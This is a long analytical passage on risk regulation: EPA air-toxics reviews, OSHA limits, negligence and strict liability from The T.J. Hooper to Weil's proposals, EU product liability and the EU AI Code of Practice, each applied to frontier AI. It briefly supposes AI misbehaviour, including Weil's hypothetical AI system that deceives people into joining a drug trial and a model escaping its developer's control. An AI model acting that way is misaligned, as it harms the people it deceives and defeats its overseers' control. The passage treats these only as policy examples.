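Within eight years of setting a best-performer standard, EPA has to assess the remaining risk and tighten the standard if it does not provide an ample margin of safety. Using the benzene figures, EPA generally requires further cuts if the maximum individual risk is above 1 in 10,000, requires none if it is below 1 in a million, and weighs cost and feasibility in between. EPA must also check at least every eight years whether control technology has improved.

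EPA has been slow to do these reviews. By November 2021 it had completed a risk review for 101 of the 119 categories that needed one, and 93 of all 169 categories had a risk or technology review overdue. Court orders or court-approved settlements required 54 of the 55 risk reviews it had completed since 2015. Each review and the resulting rule take 34 to 74 months, and in 2021 the equivalent of about 52 full-time staff handled this work and other questions about the standards. Without citizens' right to sue over missed deadlines, EPA would probably not have carried out most of the second phase.

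The EPA Office of Inspector General counted completed reviews, not tightened limits, so the effect on emissions is harder to judge. Several reviews changed little. EPA's *Proposed National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* found that the remaining risk from plants that coat paper and similar materials was acceptable and that no new technology was worth requiring. EPA (2019) proposed the same conclusion for coal- and oil-fired power stations. One of the most drastic outcomes was a ban on mercury emissions from chlorine plants that use mercury cells. But the Environmental Law Reporter attributes the ban to the technology review and a decision to go beyond the floor, and does not mention unacceptable risk.

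EPA has accepted a risk above the presumptive limit for coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. Under the existing limits, the maximum individual risk was 200 in a million, twice the benzene figure. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Coke Oven Batteries* (2005) explains why the agency judged this acceptable. Fewer than ten people faced a risk above 100 in a million, EPA expected 0.04 cancers a year, or one every 25 years, and the estimates rested on protective assumptions. About 300,000 people faced a risk above 1 in a million. EPA's reasoning is defensible, and the 1989 rules allowed it. But operators have less reason to fear that the presumptive limit will close them down if the regulator can accept twice that risk after considering the circumstances.

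The lower figure, 1 in a million, is even less binding. Environmental groups argued that the 1990 law required EPA to bring the most exposed person's risk below it. The D.C. Circuit (2008) denied their petition, so exceeding that figure only requires EPA to consider whether to do more.

The law also requires the risk review only once, even though knowledge about risk can change afterward. EPA classified chloroprene as a likely carcinogen in 2010 and ethylene oxide as a carcinogen in 2016, after it had reviewed several of the industries that emit them. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct New Residual Risk and Technology Reviews* (2021) warned that people in some areas might face unacceptable risks from the two chemicals. EPA carried out a second risk review for large chemical plants and tightened their limits in 2024.

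Technology-based limits can be easier to undo than health-based ones. In February 2026 EPA repealed the tighter limits it had set for coal-fired power stations in 2024, and the Senate declined to take up a resolution against the repeal. EPA predicted that the repeal would increase emissions of mercury and other metals. Because it had already found the remaining risk acceptable, it could withdraw the limits without revising a finding about health.

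### Workplace law stops at what is feasible

American workplace law has no equivalent of the first step in the vinyl chloride decision. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must set limits on toxic substances so that no employee suffers serious harm even after a working lifetime of exposure, but only "to the extent feasible". The Supreme Court held in 1980 that OSHA must show a significant risk before setting a limit, and in 1981 that "feasible" means capable of being done, so OSHA need not show that benefits exceed costs.

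Hexavalent chromium, which workers breathe in when they weld stainless steel or plate metal with chrome, causes lung cancer. In 2004 OSHA proposed to lower the limit from 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 1. Its final rule, *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006), set the limit at 5 because it concluded that some affected industries could not feasibly reach 1. OSHA published an estimate that exposure at the new limit for 45 years would cause 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

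| Exposure | Lifetime cancer risk, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Most exposed neighbour, EPA's presumptive limit | 1 |
| Most exposed neighbour, coke ovens in 2005 | 2 |
| Worker at OSHA's proposed chromium limit | 21 to 91 |
| Worker at OSHA's final chromium limit | 100 to 450 |
| Worker at OSHA's old chromium limit | 1,010 to 3,510 |

Some of the difference between workers and neighbours may be justified. Workers are paid and can in principle leave, and HSE also sets a higher upper limit for workers than for the public, but only by a factor of ten, whereas the factor here is at least a hundred. A federal appeals court read the statute correctly when it upheld the chromium limit in 2009. Workplace law lets work continue where the best feasible measures still leave a high risk, and the regulator can state the expected deaths without breaching any duty.

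### Ackerman and Stewart against Latin

In 1985, five years before Congress adopted the best-performer floor, the *Stanford Law Review* published an exchange on whether such rules were a good idea. Howard Latin's *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* defended uniform technology standards. Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart replied in *Reforming Environmental Law* that these standards were wasteful and that Congress should replace them with permits that firms could buy and sell.

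Their main objection was that plants differ. If two plants each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and one can remove a tonne for $10 and the other for $100, a rule that makes both halve their emissions costs $5,500. The same reduction would cost $1,000 if the first plant made all of it, and a market in permits would lead the firms to that result. Uniform rules also ignore whether anybody lives downwind. Ackerman and Stewart added that regulators are strictest with new plants, which encourages firms to keep old, dirty ones running, and that a firm has little reason to invent a better method once it has installed the approved one. They also thought that arguments about equipment hid the question of how much pollution to allow, which the public ought to decide.

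Latin answered that his opponents were comparing real technology standards with an ideal alternative. To fit a rule to each plant's costs and each neighbourhood's risks, an agency needs information that it does not have and that the regulated firms often control. Someone can also challenge each extra judgment in court. A crude standard that applies to everyone is easier to write and enforce and harder to manipulate, and he thought it would usually protect people better than a refined one that arrived years later or never.

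The record of section 112 mostly supports Latin. The health standard demanded the kind of information he had in mind, and EPA set seven sets of limits under it in twenty years. His prediction holds even within the second phase, where EPA set nearly all the technology limits but fell behind on the reviews that followed. Ackerman and Stewart could reply that permits do not require an agency to estimate the risk around each plant. Congress took advice from both sides in 1990, when the same law created the best-performer floor and a national market in permits for sulphur dioxide from power stations. A market suited sulphur dioxide because it drifts across several states. Toxic pollutants do most of their harm close to the source, so a plant that bought permits instead of cutting emissions would leave its neighbours in danger.

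The objection about innovation survives, since the floor gives a plant at the front little reason to go further.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The most useful idea in section 112 is to require controls first and judge the remaining risk later. A legislature that cannot yet measure AI risk, or say how much is acceptable, could require every developer to match the best protections in use and set a deadline for a regulator to decide whether the risk that remains is acceptable. Developers would have to act in the meantime, and the regulator could not put off the harder question indefinitely. EPA's record suggests that outsiders would need a right to sue if the regulator missed the deadline. It also suggests repeating the risk review, since a model's dangers may look very different a year after its release.

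The floor calculation transfers less well. Averaging the best 12% works in an industry with 50 plants, but 12% of a dozen developers is about one and a half companies. The rule for small categories would average the best five, which might be most of the field. The test for new plants fits better because developers release new models often. Each new model would have to be at least as well protected as the best-protected similar model, though developers would argue about which models were similar.

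Both versions require a number to compare. An inspector can get one from a factory by measuring how much pollutant leaves its chimney, and the result does not depend on how hard someone tries to get round the filter. Ziosi and colleagues' evidence on successful attacks suggests that AI safeguards lack a stable measure of this kind. A regulator could compare how long skilled testers take to defeat each developer's safeguards, but a new attack method might change the ranking.

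The eight-year gap is the bigger difficulty. Cancer risk from polluted air builds up with exposure, and is usually assumed to do so evenly over 70 years. On that assumption, a person exposed to a level of pollution that carries a lifetime risk of 200 in a million takes on about 23 in a million in the eight years before the review. A tighter limit can still prevent the rest, so the harm from the delay is bounded. An AI catastrophe could happen all at once during the interval, and a later review would not undo it. The contrast is weaker for vinyl chloride, because the cancers it causes can take twenty years to appear, so a regulator may also learn too late that harm has been accumulating.

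After a gas release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and another in West Virginia injured hundreds the next year, Congress added a separate part to section 112 for catastrophic accidents, rather than relying on the floor and the later review to prevent them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance must work out the worst case, prepare one plan to prevent it and another to respond to it, and submit both to the authorities. Every owner that handles extremely hazardous substances also has a general duty to keep its plant safe and take the steps needed to stop those substances escaping. These duties apply before an accident happens, but they set no numerical ceiling, and EPA begins its guidance on the general duty by telling owners to follow the codes and practices of their industry.

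## Negligence law and industry custom, from The T.J. Hooper to frontier AI

EPA's advice to follow an industry's codes and practices is only as good as those practices, and courts have often had to decide what to do when those practices are poor. A person injured by someone else's carelessness can sue under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, and usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A judge or jury decides after the harm how much care was reasonable. Defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in the business did.

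American courts treat compliance with industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published in Lawfare, courts usually see a failure to follow industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. When a defendant did follow them, the court can still find that the custom itself was careless. The best-known authority for this is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about coal barges.

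### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on the way to New York. A gale caught them the next day near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow sank on 10 March.

Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four had turned in to the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard radio forecasts of worsening winds. The Hooper's radio belonged to its captain and was practically useless before the voyage began. The Montrose had a home-made set that worked no better. Both captains admitted they would probably have sheltered if they had heard the forecasts.

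In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held a tug owner liable for failing to provide radios, although no statute required tugs of that kind to carry them. One captain had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe found that their use was almost universal. On his reasoning, the owner was liable because it fell below the custom of its trade.

The owner appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) upheld the result for a different reason. He found no general custom of supplying radios, because only one towing company supplied them to its tugs and the rest relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. But a good set was cheap, reasonably reliable and an obvious protection. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"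 in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what is required.

The facts were less extreme than that sentence suggests. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so Hand only had to decide that the careful operators were right and the others too slack. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a radio as common practice, which neither judge quite found. It cites the case to argue that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carries legal weight. That conclusion holds on either judge's reasoning, because a developer that ignored a cheap, published safeguard that its rivals used would have trouble defending itself.

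Hand's approach raises the duty from what an industry usually does to the best precautions it could reasonably adopt, much like the step in German law from the "generally recognised rules" to the "state of technology". It does not require adequate safety. The radio existed, so Hand did not have to consider a storm that no equipment could have predicted. In *Hysell v. Swift Co* (1899), the Missouri Court of Appeals was stricter about dangerous trades, requiring them to use every safeguard "readily attainable known to science", but that duty was also limited to attainable safeguards.

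### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed the test algebraically in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster had adjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat. But the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

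Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, so it could not recover the full cost of the sinking. He left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that custom might settle that question.

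Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and its developer can buy two safeguards. These figures are invented.

| Safeguards | Total yearly cost | Yearly chance of harm | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $5 million |
| First only | $2 million | 0.4% | $2 million |
| Both | $7 million | 0.1% | $0.5 million |

The first safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of harm on average, so leaving it out would be negligent. The second costs another $5 million and prevents $1.5 million, so reasonable care does not require it. The formula gives safety no extra weight, unlike the British duty to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

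A developer that buys the first safeguard has taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the loss if the harm happens anyway. If the model earns $3 million a year before safety spending, the developer keeps $1 million after paying for the safeguard and imposes an average of $2 million in harm on other people. Society as a whole would be better off without the model.

In principle a court could treat withdrawing the model as one more precaution. The burden would be the lost $1 million, which is less than the $2 million of harm. But courts seldom reason this way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worthwhile. This is partly because a claimant has to name a precaution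 that would have prevented the injury, and partly because a court hearing an injury claim has little evidence about what a whole activity is worth to everyone else.

Frontier AI may make the distinction harder to apply, because releasing a model is a single decision on a particular day. A claimant could argue that waiting was the missing precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if it released a powerful model without evaluating its potential for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards. The argument for waiting is much harder to make against a developer that added every known safeguard, because waiting for one that nobody has invented is close to giving up the activity.

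### When reasonable care leaves a high risk

For a few activities American law does not require proof of carelessness. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were. Lawyers call this strict liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the doctrine in section 20 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which courts consult but need not follow. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

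- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when "all actors" exercise reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

The first condition covers cases where the best known practice is not good enough. Strict liability still lets the operator continue as long as it pays for the damage. It sets no limit on risk and no point at which the operator must stop. The operator decides whether the activity is worth its full cost. In the example, the developer would expect to pay $2 million a year in damages against a $1 million profit, so it would withdraw the model.

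Courts apply the doctrine sparingly, and *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* shows why. In January 1979 Cyanamid, a chemical company, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, into a railway tank car that leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. Trial judge Moran's *Memorandum and Order* put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and recorded that about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The railroad that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up and sued. The trial court held Cyanamid strictly liable, in part because the yard was next to a residential neighbourhood and the chemical was so dangerous that even a small chance of a spill was a serious risk.

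The appeals court reversed that ruling in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (Posner, 1990). Judge Richard Posner reasoned that acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained tank car, so the leak resulted from somebody's carelessness and negligence law could deal with it. The study service Lexplug's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co. Case Brief* describes the rule as concerning the activity, here transport, and not the hazardous substance. Posner thought strict liability was useful where extra care is futile, because it gives an operator a reason to move, change or reduce the activity.

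A court that applied this reasoning to a frontier developer would first have to define the activity. "Offering software to the public" sounds ordinary, while "training systems whose abilities nobody can predict" sounds more like blasting. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that only a few firms develop frontier models, which helps a claimant argue that the activity is not in common usage. They also warn that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and seldom hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold. The section covers risks that remain when "all actors" take reasonable care, and a terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon is not taking reasonable care. On a plain reading, the section therefore fits a model that escapes its developer's control better than one that somebody misuses.

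### Weil's proposal and the replies

Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier development as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence law, he argues, a developer that did the standard safety training and testing would probably escape liability if a user got around its safeguards and ran a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. *The T.J. Hooper* weakens this argument slightly, since a claimant could point to a better safeguard that was cheap and available but not yet standard. Where no better safeguard exists, Weil seems right about the law. He concludes that a developer in that position may need to withhold the model until the known methods are good enough.

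Weil's second argument, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that developers understand their systems better than any regulator does, and that expecting to pay for all the harm gives them a reason to use that knowledge and look for new safeguards. A duty of reasonable care requires only what he calls "well-established safety practices". If developers had to pay for all the harm, courts would also no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

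Van der Merwe and colleagues would rather have regulation, if they had to choose, and use tort law to fill the gaps. They have several objections to relying on liability:

- A victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one.
- Most claims settle before judgment, so the law develops slowly.
- Judges and juries would depend on experts who often have close ties to the companies.
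- Liability works through each company's own estimate of its risk, so the firms that release most eagerly may be those that wrongly think their models are safest.

They also worry that strict liability would deter useful work. If the model in the example provided $3 million a year in benefits to people who pay nothing for it, its total benefits would exceed its costs, but strict liability would still drive it off the market. Weil answers that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, rather than excuse developers from liability for the harm they cause. This is a good answer if governments do provide the subsidies.

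Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that negligence liability may discourage companies from investigating dangers, because any danger they record becomes evidence for a future claimant. Strict liability removes this disincentive, because the company is liable whether or not it knew of the danger. A legislature could also require companies to investigate.

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the Lawfare article, also co-wrote *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organisation RAND on developers' exposure to liability under existing law and how they might reduce it. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a later panel that listed courts as one of six tools for governing AI. Another was the safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows set rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues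 are wary of safe harbours. A protected developer has less reason to do more than the rules require, and the rules may be poor while the field is young. A safe harbour would also override *The T.J. Hooper*, because a court could no longer find that the approved practice fell short of reasonable care.

### Damages beyond a developer's means

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer has $50 billion and its model does $1 trillion of damage, the developer loses $50 billion, the same as it would after $50 billion of damage. It has no financial reason to prevent the other $950 billion. This problem is central for AI because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. After the worst of them, there might be no courts and nobody left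 to sue.

Weil proposes charging developers for these risks when a smaller accident exposes them. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

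The jury would have to estimate that 0.2%, which experts cannot now do with any confidence. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on some such estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have the advantage of having seen a system fail. He accepts that his proposal also works badly if small failures, or "warning shots", are rare. If only one such deployment in ten ended in a lawsuit, the developer would pay $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk, unless the court multiplied the award by ten. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten, they could cover only ten times that loss.

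American law is also a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil's award is also 200 times the ordinary damages, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil thinks state courts could make the reform themselves, but they cannot remove a constitutional limit.

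His insurance proposal is more practical. A developer would need liability cover that grows with the dangerous capabilities of its model, and could not deploy the model without it unless investors put up enough money instead. This requirement would work as a stop rule, with an insurer judging whether the model was safe enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could do this, because insurers usually cap their cover and may find catastrophic AI risk impossible to price. A cap would bring back the original problem above the insured amount, and if insurers refused to offer cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

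The United States handled the same problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. Weil rejects the Act as a model for AI. He argues that society can afford to bear the largest nuclear losses because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but that nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

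Tort law does not cover some harms, however large. Nobody can sue over a distorted election, and a victim could not recover damages from a developer whose published model helped rivals catch up and so pushed a third company into a careless release. Weil agrees that other policies would have to deal with these cases.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

European product liability is already strict. Under a 1985 directive, a producer pays for injuries from a defective product whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the directive's "development risk" defence, a producer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation.

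Britain wrote the defence into its law by asking what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission sued in case C-300/95, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence. The Court of Justice dismissed the action in 1997 because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But the judges interpreted the defence narrowly. It depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence, provided that it was accessible at the time, and not on the usual practices of the producer's industry. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, suggested that a study published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria, might not be accessible to a European producer.

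The defence covers dangers that nobody could have discovered, but not known dangers that nobody could remove. In 2001 the English High Court applied the directive to claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The judge rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some donated blood was infected, even though for part of the period they had no test to find it. On that reasoning, a developer that knows users can defeat its safeguards could not rely on the lack of a fix, though American negligence law would probably be less strict. Under the directive, the claimant would still have to show that the product was defective.

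Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, which settles a long-running doubt, and covers AI systems. Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence but extends the relevant time to the period when the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that can still update its model therefore has to keep up with new research after release. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

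The directive is a limited check on catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to their property or loss of their data, so the victims of Weil's internet scam could not use it to recover the money they lost. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but Kierans and colleagues report that it abandoned the plan in early 2025.

Member states can exclude the development-risk defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries may also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific categories of product, and the exclusions must be proportionate and justified by the public interest. A government could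 try to use this power for AI systems. If it succeeded, developers there would be liable even for harm from defects that no one could have found.

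## The EU Code of Practice: state of the art and acceptable risk in one text

Product liability law decides who pays after a defective product causes harm. The European Union also regulates AI developers before harm occurs, through the AI Act of 2024. The Act covers the most capable models in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in more detail one way to comply with them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and the European Commission published the final text in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods and bars them from going ahead with a model unless the risk is acceptable.

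### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's Q&A on the Code describes systemic risk as specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models and as having a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it.

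CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for these developers, whom the Act calls providers:

- They must evaluate their models in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks.
- They must track and report serious incidents.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

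Article 55 refers to the state of the art only in requiring that evaluation protocols and tools reflect it. For security, it requires an "adequate" level of protection. It attaches no standard to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk, or what a provider must do if its model is still dangerous after every possible mitigation.

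The Act is more explicit about "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Article 8 requires these systems to meet the Act's standards in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Despite its name, this benchmark is close to the lowest of the three German grades in the Kalkar decision, because it depends on what the field already accepts. Article 9 requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. The provider must also design out risks "as far as technically feasible", which does not mention cost.

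Article 9 therefore seems to combine adequacy with best practice, much as the British test does. However, its third paragraph limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. On a strict reading, a danger that nobody knows how to reduce falls outside the article, so the ceiling on risk would not apply where it matters most. A broader reading would cover the whole of any risk that the provider can partly reduce.

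In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised the Commission's original version of these provisions, which required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible", having regard to the state of the art. They thought this unworkable, especially if courts read it narrowly, and preferred European Parliament amendments that introduced reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. They used negligence law and the EU's rules on medical devices to explain what a reasonable judgment would involve. They also argued that decisions about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, with guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. Article 9 as adopted requires a judgment about acceptable risk but leaves the provider to make it, at least at first.

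The Act therefore sets an explicit test of acceptable risk for recruitment software but not for a model that might help somebody build a weapon. The Code, drafted by experts, adds a test for such models.

### How the Code defines the state of the art

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text of the chapter, including its glossary. Three definitions matter most:

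- Best practice is whatever the providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks.
- The state of the art lies beyond best practice, at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology".
- An appropriate measure is one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it is a best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

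Best practice in this sense depends on the opinion of the companies that the rule is supposed to restrain, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Because they placed the state of the art beyond best practice, a provider cannot defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do the same. This avoids the problem that Learned Hand saw in the towing trade. It also makes the standard less certain, because an inspector can find out what a dozen companies do, but people can disagree in good faith about whether last month's promising research paper is part of the "forefront".

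METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes the definition literally and interprets the Code as requiring developers to exceed best practice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote it as sample text for developers who want to comply with the Code. METR says it does not believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. This caveat shows that a developer could cover every heading in the Code without meeting either benchmark.

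The chapter's first recital, an introductory statement that guides interpretation of the rest, links the definitions to the level of risk. The Code's signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. The developer of a harmless model can therefore avoid some of the expense of a pure best-practice rule, although "conclusively" is a demanding condition.

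The detailed commitments apply different standards to different tasks.

| Task | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | State of the art |
| Evaluating the model, modelling the risk and estimating it | At least the state of the art |
| Testing whether mitigations survive attack | At least the state of the art |
| Choosing safety mitigations | Appropriate, so that the risk is acceptable |
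| Choosing security mitigations | Appropriate to the provider's security goal, so that the risk is acceptable |
| Deciding whether to proceed | The risk must be acceptable |

The Code mostly uses best-available practice to govern how a provider measures risk, and adequacy to govern how far the provider must reduce it. This division is sensible because an adequacy benchmark is only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it, and a regulator can demand the best known methods but not a perfect estimate. But even the best known methods may be too imprecise, so a provider can do all the measuring the Code requires and still not know whether its model's risk is acceptable.

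### From the framework to the decision

Under Commitment 1, each signatory adopts a state-of-the-art safety framework to keep systemic risks acceptable. The framework must describe the signatory's criteria for acceptable risk and the mitigations it will need as its models grow more capable. It must also include an estimate of when the signatory expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The signatory gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

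Measure 4.1 requires a signatory's criteria to include tiers of increasing danger for each of four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The signatory must be able to measure whether a model has reached each tier. The tiers must be capability thresholds, defined by what a model can do, though a signatory may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

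The signatory then has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that they are. It must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do.
- Somebody may get round the mitigations or switch them off.

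The Code does not set the size of the margin. It accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as in numbers.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories will "only proceed" with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them to an acceptable level before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from customers who already have it. It must then add mitigations and repeat the whole assessment.

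The rule covers development and internal use as well as release. A signatory must complete a full assessment at least before it puts the model on the market, but during training it can rely on quicker tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework.

A signatory sends the AI Office a report, in effect a safety case, explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The Office does not license models and may read the argument for the first time on the day of release, whereas the German and American nuclear authorities had to be satisfied before a reactor ran.

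The Code requires much more frequent reviews after release than the EPA, which reviews the risk from toxic air pollutants once. A signatory must update its report if something seriously undermines the case that a model's risk is acceptable, such as a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

### A model that has every safeguard and still fails

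In the invented example, the capable model had an unmitigated risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, and the best known measures removed 90% of the risk. Suppose its developer signs the Code and writes that ceiling into its framework. The developer also defines a biology tier for models that can guide someone without specialist training through making a dangerous pathogen, and multiplies every risk estimate by three as a safety margin.

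A quick test during training suggests that the model has reached the biology tier. The developer does a full assessment with the best methods available and estimates the unmitigated risk at 1 in 1,000. It has filtered the training data, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens users' requests and the model's answers, and hires skilled attackers to test these defences. No other developer does more, and no researcher has published anything better. The remaining risk is 1 in 10,000, or 3 in 10,000 with the margin, which is thirty times the ceiling.

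Even if a developer has met every state-of-the-art duty in the Code, Measure 4.2 forbids it to release a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. The developer cannot excuse a release by pointing to the state of the art, because under the Code's definition an "appropriate" measure may have to go beyond it. The Code reaches the same result as the Kalkar decision.

The developer could still offer the model to a few vetted laboratories. Suppose this cuts the remaining risk by another factor of thirty.

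| Terms of release | Estimated yearly risk | Risk with the safety margin | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, no mitigations | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | No |
| General release, best known mitigations | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | No |
| Vetted laboratories only, best known mitigations | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, just |

Vetting customers works for this risk because the danger comes from the wrong person using the model. If the danger were that the model might escape its developer's control, vetting would help much less, and the developer might also have to stop using the model internally.

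A weak model may pose an acceptable risk without state-of-the-art mitigations, and the Code is less clear about whether the developer must still adopt them. Suppose a model poses a risk of 1 in a million without any mitigations. That is within the ceiling even after the margin, so the developer may proceed. The first recital suggests that the developer should often adopt state-of-the-art measures anyway, since it has not conclusively ruled out the risk. But the commitment on safety mitigations requires only what is appropriate for making the risk acceptable, and the developer can argue that no further measure is "necessary" when the risk is already acceptable. The final Code has no clear equivalent of the British duty to keep reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate.

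### Who sets the ceiling

The weakest point in this procedure is that the developer sets the ceiling. If the developer in the example had chosen 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the model would have passed, and the public would have faced thirty times as much risk under the same rule.

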